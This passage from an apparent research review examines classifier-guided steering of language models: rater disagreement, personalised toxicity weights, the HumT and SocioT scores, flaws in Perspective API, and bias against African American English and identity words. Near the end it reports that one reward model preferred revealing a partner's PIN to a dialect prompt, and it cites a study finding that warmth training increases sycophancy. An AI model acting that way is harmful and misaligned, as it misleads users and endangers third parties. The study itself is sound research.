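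Averaging keeps more information, but Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then discarded half the corpus. They sorted the requests by average score and counted how often all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite. On Wikipedia, the raters all agreed on 62 percent of the least polite quarter and 51 percent of the most polite, but on only 8 and 3 percent of the two quarters in between. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since an average near zero usually means that some ratings were positive and others negative. They trained the classifier only on the top and bottom quarters, as did *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) when it reused the corpus. The reported accuracies also come from those quarters. Language models write many sentences of middling politeness, and nobody has checked the classifier on them.

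Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared classifiers' accuracy on unanimous and disputed posts. They used HateXplain, a collection in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the three disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A classifier trained on majority labels matched the label for 80 percent of unanimous posts and 58 percent of disputed ones. Training on the proportions of votes made no difference. Giving the model a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaging the outputs lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55 percent. Raters who chose different labels had mostly highlighted overlapping words as their reason, so careless reading is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

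Much of that gap is unavoidable, though. If 60 percent of readers would call a post hateful and 40 percent would call it offensive, and the three raters assigned to it disagree, the minority view wins the vote 40 percent of the time. Even a classifier with perfect information about readers' opinions would match the label in only 60 percent of such cases. The low accuracy therefore reflects the labels as much as the models. More worryingly, the classifier trained on majority labels remained confident when it was wrong. Its average confidence was 0.71 on errors at the border between hateful and offensive, compared with 0.50 for the version with separate outputs.

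The choice of raters can also decide the outcome. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, cites a finding that changing a panel's make-up altered 14 percent of toxicity verdicts.

### Fitting the score to one reader

If readers differ, a developer could steer toward the judgement of the person who will read the text. The largest test of this idea is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021). (This is a different Kumar from the one behind MuCoLa.) They had 17,280 people rate 20 social media comments each, with five raters per comment, and found some disagreement on 85 percent of the 107,620 comments. The figure is high partly because they picked many comments from the range of Perspective scores where pilot raters had disagreed most.

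In another pilot, people described in their own words what makes a post toxic, and two researchers sorted the answers by theme, such as insults, threats or profanity. The researchers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of at least 0.9. Sorting by theme is close to labelling a topic. Two researchers with a shared list of themes are likely to agree more than five strangers, but the difference in agreement is still large.

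The researchers then chose a cut-off on Perspective's score for each person, to predict which comments that person wanted removed. Accuracy averaged 0.68, compared with 0.37 for one cut-off shared by everybody. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the shared cut-off did worse than a coin toss, and reversing all its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 0.63. It did so badly because the researchers had chosen it to catch unwanted comments, which also produced many false alarms. They also fitted each personal cut-off to about twenty ratings, apparently the same ones they tested it on. Cut-offs for whole groups, such as an age bracket or a religious group, raised accuracy to 0.44 at most, which fits the small group differences in Pei and Jurgens' data.

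Personal classifiers are least accurate for the people who would need them most, those who disagree most with other raters. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, where they trained 15 algorithms to predict individual ratings in 46 datasets, including the English politeness corpus. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement added 0.025 of the scale's squared range to the squared error, or 0.4 on a five-point scale. People who supplied fewer ratings were no harder to predict. Some of the effect is inevitable, because people who click at random both disagree with others and are unpredictable, but people with consistent minority views probably account for part of it.

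Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, applied personal preferences to decoding. The classifier is Detoxify, an open toxicity model that returns six scores, among them insult, profanity and identity attack. Each user has six weights, and the program scores each of the 20 likeliest tokens v as

ln P(v | prefix) − α · Σ_c w_c · T_c(v)

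where T_c is Detoxify's score for category c once v is added, and w_c is the user's weight for that category. Coroi took the weights from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies. A user who gave low ratings to replies with high insult scores gets a high weight for insults. The target was the set of Perspective scores of the reply that the same user had accepted in the original conversation.

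Steering Llama 3.1 8B this way brought its replies 21 percent closer to the targets, and two versions that steered more selectively brought them 19 and 15 percent closer. The average error fell only from 0.011 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most replies were harmless to begin with. Coroi compared the steered model with an unsteered one, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from personal weights, and using the same weights for everybody might have worked as well.

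A second test bears more directly on that, because if the weights work, scores should fall the most in the categories a user weights most heavily. Coroi measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the reductions are proportional to the weights. The median was 0.845 with the user's own weights and 0.765 with a random other user's. The difference is statistically significant, but differences in what users ask about could produce it even if their tastes were the same. Somebody who often asks about religion will see more replies with high identity-attack scores and so tends to get a higher weight for that category. The test questions came from the same people, so that category could also have more room to fall in the test.

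In one example, a preference about tone also changed the content of the reply. A user with a high weight for identity attacks asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unsteered reply began with conquests, wars and terrorism, while the steered reply discussed compassion and tolerance. Steering lowered the identity-attack score from 0.28 to 0.06.

### HumT and SocioT: scores without labelled examples

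Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, avoid the labelling step. They score a text by asking which kind of speaker it would probably come from. GPT-2 computes the probability of the text after phrases from two opposed sets, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio:

T(s) = ln [ Σ P(s after a phrase in the first set) / Σ P(s after a phrase in the second set) ]

HumT measures human-like tone. The related scores for four social qualities are called SocioT.

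| Score | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like tone | "He said", "She said" | "It said" |
| Closeness | "My friend said", and the same with partner, girlfriend, boyfriend, husband and wife | "The stranger said" |
| Warmth | "The friend said", and the same with lover, mentor and idol | "The stranger said", and the same with enemy, examiner and dictator |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" |
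| Status | "He commanded", "He proclaimed", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He mentioned", "He asked" |

Suppose GPT-2 assigns "Hello!" a probability of 0.003 after "He said", 0.005 after "She said" and 0.002 after "It said". The score for human-like tone is ln(0.008/0.002) = 1.39, and the score for femininity is ln(0.005/0.003) = 0.51. Computer code would get a negative score for human-like tone. The scores use only the first 300 characters of a text, so greetings and pleasantries strongly affect them.

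GeDi makes the same comparison between its two markers, but Cheng and colleagues use ordinary English phrases and do not fine-tune GPT-2. If "He said", "She said" and "It said" are equally common, a score of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. In principle, a program could use the difference at each token to steer a model, as Dekoninck and colleagues do with two differently prompted copies of a chat model, but Cheng and colleagues use the scores only to measure texts and choose training data.

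For validation, four students labelled 600 texts, 120 for each score, half written by language models and half from the web. They decided whether each text seemed to come from a human-like source, a warm person, a feminine person and so on. Kappa was above 0.6 for human-like tone and closeness, above 0.4 for warmth and femininity, and lower still for status in web text. Texts that most of the students labelled positive had significantly higher scores, and the sign of the score matched the label more often than chance. The scores carry some information about each quality, although a significant difference is weak evidence that a measure is good. The students also knew what the scores were meant to capture, because they were working on closely related research. The researchers chose them for that reason, since they wanted to measure dominant stereotypes and not how people really speak.

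### Can one social quality move alone?

In text written by language models, human-like tone correlated positively with closeness (0.87), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45), and negatively with status (−0.80). Cheng and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that sounds human also tends to sound like an intimate, female subordinate, which reinforces a stereotype about assistants.

Such correlations make it harder to steer one quality alone. If the scores of a model's possible replies follow a joint normal distribution, and developers fine-tune with a KL penalty until the average human-like tone drops by one standard deviation, then closeness drops by 0.87 standard deviations, warmth drops by 0.45, and status rises by 0.80, even though the developers were trying to change only tone. They can add a reward term that holds closeness steady, but the same change in tone then requires about four times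 the KL divergence from the base model (1/(1 − 0.87²)). Holding warmth steady instead requires only 1.25 times.

The calculation depends on the correlations, and the measuring method may have produced part of them because the phrase sets overlap. "Friend" is in the first set for both closeness and warmth, and "The stranger said" is in the second set for both, so a text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability when the speaker is a stranger scores higher on closeness and warmth. "She said" counts toward both human-like tone and femininity. But human-like tone and closeness, which have the strongest correlation, share no phrases, so overlap can't directly explain that correlation. Cheng and colleagues also removed phrases one at a time and in pairs, and the results held.

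Grammar is a more likely source of trouble. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a question after "He asked" and to a statement after "He proclaimed". In the researchers' examples, "What is cryptography?" scores low on status and "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" scores high. So a chatbot that ends with "How can I help you?" scores lower on status because it asks a question, whatever the speaker's rank.

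The scores may also partly reflect a more general difference, that between talk and writing. Scores for human-like tone, closeness, warmth and femininity rise with personal pronouns and social words, and fall with long words and analytical language. For status the pattern is roughly reversed. GPT-2 has presumably learned that "My friend said" introduces chat and that "It said" often introduces an official statement. The correlations between the scores were weaker on web text, which contains less conversation, so they depend on the mix of texts as well as on the phrases. The published correlations also compare replies to different questions. A greeting and a program differ on every score, but a developer steering a model needs to know how the possible replies to one question vary.

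In collections where people had chosen between two replies to the same question, the preferred reply was on average less human-like, more distant, less warm, less feminine and higher in status. This is some evidence that the scores move together within a question, but it doesn't show how strongly. The students' labels don't show whether people perceive the qualities as linked, because the students seem to have labelled a separate sample of texts for each one.

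### DumT: training a model to sound less human

DumT uses HumT to choose training data. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. This reduced human-like tone significantly, and by more than training on 500 random pairs from the same collections.

They then picked 500 test questions on which the new model's reply was noticeably less human-like than the original model's, and asked three people to choose between the two replies. The new model won 40 percent of the time and the original 36 percent, which is not a significant difference. Those who preferred the new model praised its brevity, and one disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry". Others chose the original because it was friendlier, which suggests that making the replies less human-like also removed some warmth.

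The claim that DumT preserves performance rests on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model rates the better of two answers higher. The overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.70, but scores on some parts of the benchmark changed much more. On one set of easy chat comparisons, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, where guessing would give 0.50. Training on the random pairs took that score to 0.22, so it caused most of the drop. The filter for tone seems to have caused another loss. On harmless questions that look dangerous, where the better answer is a helpful one, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.49, but it stayed at 0.74 after training on the random pairs.

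Some of the gains are equally superficial. In one set of mathematics problems, 94 percent of the wrong answers contain the word "I" and almost none of the right ones do. Cheng and colleagues themselves point out that a model trained to avoid a personal tone can pick the right answer to these problems without following the mathematics.

### One company's score as the standard

The Perspective API, which supplied most of the toxicity figures in this literature, had problems at every step from definition to score. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and tends to drive people out of the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training data required only one of the two, so a rude joke that keeps everyone talking could be labelled toxic without meeting the definition. The second part of the definition is also doubtful, because in one experiment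 people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

The score is also hard to interpret. Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, while real discussions contain far fewer. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean only an 11 percent chance in a forum where 5 percent of comments are toxic. The survey of 17,280 people did find far less toxicity than the scores implied. Raters judged only about half of the comments scored above 0.9 to be toxic. In a sample of the 100 worst overestimates, 82 contained profanity that raters didn't mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. Among the 100 worst underestimates, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. The scores may not be comparable between languages either. In *Toxic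 Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text.

Jigsaw also gave users no version number to cite when it retrained the model. Pozzobon and colleagues found that scores shifted enough to change the ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used language model benchmark.

Researchers nevertheless used Perspective at nearly every stage of their work. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by main use, 83 tested Perspective or compared other systems with it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data. When a model is optimised and evaluated with the same score, as with Quark, the evaluation can't reveal the score's mistakes. A model that learns never to swear affectionately gets a better toxicity score, and the evaluation doesn't detect the loss. Overoptimisation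 is harder to notice for the same reason.

Testing with a second classifier helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Coroi steered with Detoxify and tested with Perspective to avoid this circularity, but Detoxify was trained on comments released for competitions by Jigsaw, which built Perspective, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it offers no help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues looked at the likely replacements and found none with both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its name can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, has weights that can stay fixed, but it applies whatever policy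 the user writes into the prompt. Each study therefore has its own definition of toxicity, and researchers can compare the results of two studies only if both publish the prompt.

Hartmann and colleagues also want a successor's score to reflect how many people agree that a text is toxic, rather than how confident the model is. This would give steering methods a different target. A score of 0.6 would mean that six readers in ten consider the text toxic, and a developer would have to decide whether that is enough agreement to justify suppressing it.

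## Whose language does a biased classifier push out?

Many of a toxicity classifier's mistakes fall on the same kinds of harmless text, so a model steered with it writes less of those kinds. If the mistakes were random, steering would instead make the model slightly worse at everything. Researchers have mostly studied two kinds of harmless text, African American English (AAE) and text that names minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". AAE is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammar, in which "he at home" needs no "is" and "he be driving" describes a habit.

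### How harmless words come to signal toxicity

Much of the problem with dialect comes from the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE as offensive. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters called fewer of the tweets offensive, so some of the original labels came from people who had misread the dialect. In a 2022 study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

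A classifier can penalize identity words even when every training label is correct. Much abuse names the group it attacks, so "gay" turns up more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Suppose that 10 percent of the comments in a training set are toxic, and that "gay" appears in 5 percent of the toxic comments and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Then 36 percent of the comments containing the word are toxic. In a whole comment, the other words usually show whether it is toxic. But steering scores prefixes, and a prefix that ends in "gay" may contain no other evidence. For such a prefix, raising the estimated probability of toxicity from 0.10 to 0.36 would be correct for this training set.

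Steering methods differ in how strongly they act on that estimate. FUDGE would make "gay" less likely by a factor of 1.4 relative to a word that is equally common in toxic and harmless comments. DExperts, which squares the odds at α = 2, would make it less likely by a factor of 25.

Even a perfect classifier would reduce mentions of some groups. If the base model itself wrote abuse 36 percent of the time after "gay", sampling from P(X | a) would also cut the word's relative probability by a factor of 1.4, because conditioning discards the abusive texts without replacing them with harmless texts about gay people. Developers who want the model to mention a group as often as before, but without the abuse, have to make that a separate requirement.

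Dialect can correlate more strongly with toxicity labels than identity words do. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports correlations from a widely used set of 86,000 labelled tweets. The correlation with the toxicity label was 0.41 for a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English and only 0.04 for neutral identity words. However, those words appeared in about 4 percent of the tweets, which limits how strongly they could correlate with a label as common as toxicity.

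### Four detoxification methods and two dialects

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of steering with classifiers like these. The study applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and best-of-ten selection with a toxicity classifier. All four relied on online comments that Jigsaw released.

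Xu and colleagues first measured perplexity on existing tweets, without having the models generate text. A rise in perplexity means that the steered model has become less likely to write such text. They used harmless tweets in AAE and versions of the same tweets that people had rewritten in white-aligned English, the mainstream variety. The content is the same, so a difference between the two sets cannot be due to topic. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minorities. Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those that mention minorities.

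The gap between dialects grew with control strength. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi's control, the ratio rose to nearly 400. Perplexity is an average per token, so a ratio of 3 makes a ten-token AAE phrase about 59,000 times less likely than a white-aligned phrase of the same length, and a ratio of 400 makes it about 10^26 times less likely.

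That figure probably overstates the effect on text generated with GeDi. At GeDi's usual strength of 30, perplexity on the tweets was almost infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparisons. Yet Krause and colleagues got readable text at 30. A model generating text can pick from the tokens GeDi favours, but a perplexity test scores every token in a tweet, including some the model would never pick.

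Part of the 2.1-fold rise on white-aligned text probably comes from domain shift rather than bias, since the methods learned from comments but were tested on tweets. Domain shift could also explain part of the gap between dialects if AAE tweets differ more from the comments than their rewritten versions do, which seems likely because AAE is rare in most collections. The cause would then be a lack of examples rather than wrong labels, but the model would still have become worse at AAE. The comparison with identity words is less certain, because Xu and colleagues collected those tweets separately and the topics differ.

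In the second test, the researchers prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned ones. Crowdworkers compared continuations from plain GPT-2 and a steered model on toxicity, topic, fluency and style. All four steering methods reduced toxicity. But the steered models did worse on every measure of quality after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones, and the gap was largest for staying on topic. On that measure, crowdworkers preferred GeDi only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. One prompt described a confrontation with a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u" and the white-aligned version in ordinary English.

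The human ratings show the same pattern as the perplexities, but they come from a small trial. If each prompt went to one randomly chosen method, as the description suggests, each method had only about a dozen prompts per dialect. Xu and colleagues blame the biased training labels partly on crowdworkers who don't know AAE well, and the same unfamiliarity could have affected the ratings of style and fluency.

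People who write to a chatbot in AAE may have to switch to mainstream English to get a sensible reply. Xu and colleagues expect similar failures with other attributes, since sentiment datasets also contain racial bias.

### What the remaining high scores contain

Welbl and colleagues reduced automatic toxicity scores almost to zero. With output filtering alone, their model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.05. Also removing toxic documents from the training data lowered it to 0.01. Adding PPLM to both methods lowered the probability for unprompted text to 0.00.

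They then asked people to rate the continuations. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, so the methods did work. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, people found far fewer toxic than their scores would predict, and after the strongest interventions most were false alarms. This is expected. Suppose 50 continuations out of 1,000 score high, and 40 of those are toxic. If a method removes 95 percent of the toxic ones and 20 percent of the false alarms, ten high scores remain, and eight are false alarms.

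Many of the false alarms mentioned minorities. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". The model didn't necessarily use the word often, but a developer who lowered its toxicity score further would have done so partly by removing mentions of gay people, and this would have counted as an improvement.

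### Losses from filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues trained three models on C4, a large collection of web pages, keeping only documents that Perspective scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the collection. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted text about as well as a model with less than a third as many parameters trained on unfiltered C4.

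Filtering raised loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, loss on Wikipedia sentences was nearly the same for actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. On tweets, loss was already higher for AAE (5.53) than for white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

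The main coverage losses in these experiments came from filtering the training data, not from decoding. When Welbl and colleagues filtered finished continuations instead, loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between groups.

However, they also proved that such a small rise says very little about bias. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model's probability for a text X is P(X), multiplied by the chance that the filter accepts X and divided by the overall acceptance rate. The chance of acceptance is at least ε, and the overall rate is at most 1, so the new probability is at least ε · P(X). For a text of n tokens this gives

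loss after filtering ≤ loss before filtering + ln(1/ε) / n

If ε = 0.01 and texts are 100 tokens long, a filter that rejects 99 of every 100 texts about actresses and accepts everything else raises the loss on those texts by at most 0.046 per token. That is about half the smallest rise that Welbl and colleagues measured. The model could therefore almost stop writing about actresses with little change in its loss. So a small difference in loss is not evidence of fairness, though a large one is evidence of bias.

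The bound covers only filters that accept or reject whole texts. GeDi and PPLM change the probabilities at every token, and those changes multiply over a text. This is why Xu and colleagues measured large effects from decoding while Welbl and colleagues measured small ones.

Welbl and colleagues also report more reassuring results. Raters found the detoxified models' text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the standard model's, with differences of at most 4 percent. But those ratings came from ordinary web prompts, so they don't conflict with the drop that Xu and colleagues found after AAE prompts. Welbl and colleagues did use tweets in both dialects as prompts when they compared toxicity.

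| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, standard model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, most filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, standard model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, most filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The Perspective figures are toxicity probabilities and the human figures are average ratings, so only the comparison between columns is meaningful. Perspective's scores suggest that the models respond more toxically to AAE, but human raters saw no clear difference. With 100 continuations per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the raters could have missed a modest gap. Still, part of the gap in Perspective's scores probably comes from the classifier's own bias.

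Later work confirms that data filters remove AAE disproportionately. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined twelve open training collections and found AAE in at most 0.18 percent of documents. C4 is available with and without a filter that drops every page containing a word on a blocklist. By the paper's counts, this filter removes about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those in AAE. Of 16 automatic filters, many based on quality or toxicity classifiers, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English.

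These counts rely on an automatic detector to identify AAE, and human annotators found no features of the dialect in more than half of the C4 texts they checked. Many of these texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The word filter also removed many texts that annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable, so not everything it removed was a loss to AAE speakers.

### Do reward models prefer mainstream English?

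Reward models can learn the same biases from the people whose judgements they are trained on. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of replies from RewardBench. They used rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate the prompts and replies into AAE, then checked how often each model still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the reply that supplied the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

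All 17 models also scored the translated replies lower overall than the mainstream versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But this result depends heavily on the translation. AAE speakers had judged the grammar rules accurate, but rated text produced with the pronunciation rules only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that penalises odd spelling would penalise such text whatever its dialect.

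To check, Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of tweets and transcribed speech in which people had written both the AAE and mainstream English versions. The effects were mostly small. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test has its own weakness, because the texts were not replies to anything, so the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. The evidence that the models are less accurate on AAE is therefore better than the evidence that they generally score it lower, although natural AAE replies to real prompts would strengthen both.

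*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no consistent penalty for AAE. Yang gave ten reward models each reasoning problem in both AAE and mainstream English, with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher for mainstream English in problems about algorithms and for AAE in problems about logic and planning. No effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations. When Yang scored single tokens as one-word answers, those found only in AAE texts scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts. Any penalty for AAE therefore does not come simply from its vocabulary, as it would with a list of banned words.

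All 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested also scored mainstream replies to AAE prompts higher than AAE replies, again in tests that used the machine translations. Training on such rewards would teach a chatbot to answer everyone in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote AAE as less trustworthy than one that wrote standard English. A developer could reasonably decide that a chatbot should understand AAE without imitating it, but that would not justify lower accuracy on what AAE speakers write.

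Reward models also penalise some identity words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. In one model, "homosexuals" came almost last out of roughly 128,000 tokens, among fragments of computer code. This is weak evidence on its own, since the word would be a strange answer. The results for "Jews" are stronger evidence, because the word appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers a search could find both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. A model that had learned hostility should have scored the word higher for the worst thing, so the pattern looks more like avoidance of the word itself. Christian and colleagues attribute this to training data in which such words appear mostly in rejected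 replies.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with those of visitors to a website, who had ranked some 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the visitors and 6,591st on average among the models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and the study didn't test whether a chatbot trained on these rewards would avoid the words.

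### Newer classifiers and filters

With Perspective closing, developers will rely more on other classifiers, and several have similar problems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model. Its developer also made Detoxify, the classifier that Coroi used for personalised steering. On average, AAE text scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard English and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". A difference in averages shows bias only if the two sets of text are equally toxic. If much of the difference is bias, personalised steering could make it worse, because users who most want to avoid identity attacks would give the greatest weight to the category with the largest error.

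*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output. The audit used sentences from the web that at least one of the filters had flagged.

| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender people mentioned | Transgender people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5 percent | 76.8 percent |
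| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 percent | 38.1 percent |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 percent | 48.1 percent |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 percent | 68.3 percent |

The guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But these flag rates are not error rates, because sentences that mention different groups may contain different amounts of harmful material. For instance, more of the sentences about transgender people on the web might come from pornography.

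To help separate errors from justified flags, two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 and would have kept 91.3 percent of the sentences the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which makes mistakes look more common than they are. The comparison is also imperfect because the annotators considered whether to remove a document from training data, while the guardrails judged whether a sentence was safe. The study is good evidence that the systems flag much harmless text, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap between groups is unfair.

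Developers can reduce false alarms by choosing a different classifier, but the new one usually misses more harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators on the same set of about 1,400 items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, including a personal disclosure, and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10 percent of the harmless items but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better overall, flagging 10 percent of the harmless items and missing 19 percent of the harmful ones. The test did not cover dialect.

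The newer studies examine classifiers, filters and reward models separately. None repeats Xu and colleagues' experiment by steering a current language model and then measuring what it writes in AAE or about minorities. Classifiers have clearly remained biased since GPT-2, but it is unknown how much of that bias today's steering methods pass on. Even without steering, current models handle AAE less well. In Yang's tests, nine open models lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems written in AAE, compared with at most 1.2 for problems with typing errors or in translation. Every family of models did worse on AAE, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

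### How well the remedies work

For identity words, the most direct remedy is to add harmless examples. In the invented training set of 10,000 comments above, about 380 more harmless comments containing "gay" would make the word equally common in both classes. The classifier would then have no basis for penalising the word, which would also cancel out in GeDi or DExperts. Sabadin and colleagues report some indirect support for this from a 2021 test. Four hate-speech classifiers classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right about only 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "queer" in a sentence about queer rights. This fits the remedy because harmless swearing is common in training data, while harmless uses of slurs are rare.

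Adding examples doesn't help with dialect if raters go on mislabelling them. Zhou and colleagues tried several other remedies on a classifier trained on the labelled tweets. The first was debiased training, in which a second model learns to predict toxicity from dialect alone, so that the main classifier is less likely to learn the same shortcut. The second was to train only on the one-third of tweets that were hardest for a classifier, since it may learn shortcuts from the easy ones.

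The third remedy corrected the labels. The language model GPT-3 rewrote AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the original's label. This affected 954 tweets, or 12 percent of the AAE tweets labelled toxic. The three lead researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent of them on average.

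The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets. For a separate collection of tweets, it also shows the racial gap, which is the difference between the shares flagged for African American and white authors.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8 percent | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 16.1 percent | 5.1 points |
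| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 percent | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7 percent | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels worked best on both measures, although it removed only about a third of the racial gap. The true benefit may be larger or smaller. The test labels came from the same raters as the training labels, so some test tweets labeled toxic are probably harmless. The racial gap measures bias only if both groups of authors write toxic tweets equally often, as Zhou and colleagues assume. They also warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, because the model was probably trained on little AAE and can add toxicity.

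Debiasing worked better for swearwords. Training designed to make the classifier ignore them reduced the false alarm rate on harmless tweets containing swearwords from 65 to 44 percent, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94 to 90 percent. Swearwords often indicate toxicity, so a classifier that ignores them loses useful evidence.

Better labels would have to come from people. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as raters, and Sap's experiment suggests that even telling other raters about the dialect would help. Neither would produce full agreement, because raters who know the dialect can still disagree about what a language model should say. The annotators for *Data Caricatures* had experience with AAE and linguistics. They agreed substantially on whether a native speaker had probably written a text (kappa 0.62), but hardly at all on whether a language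 model should be allowed to write it (0.19).

Developers can also steer less strongly. Xu and colleagues found that the gap between dialects grew with control strength under every method for which perplexity could measure it, so a weaker setting reduces the harm to AAE but lets more toxicity through. A more lenient threshold for AAE also lets more toxicity through. Sabadin and colleagues point out that this reduces protection for people who speak the dialect, since some abuse aimed at them is in AAE. If a classifier gives harmless and abusive messages in AAE similar scores, no threshold can separate them.

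## What does making a model warmer do to its accuracy and its users?

Even an unbiased classifier can have unwanted side effects, because steering toward one quality also brings in whatever accompanies it in the model's text. Suppose a base model gives warm answers to medical questions 20 percent of the time, and 30 percent of its warm answers and 10 percent of its plain ones are wrong, for an overall error rate of 14 percent. Sampling from P(X | warm) with a perfect warmth classifier would raise the error rate to 30 percent, because conditioning on warmth preserves the base model's link between warmth and error.

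### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmer models are less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, with instructions to make each reply warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o itself. After two passes through the data, the models' replies scored higher on SocioT's measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer.

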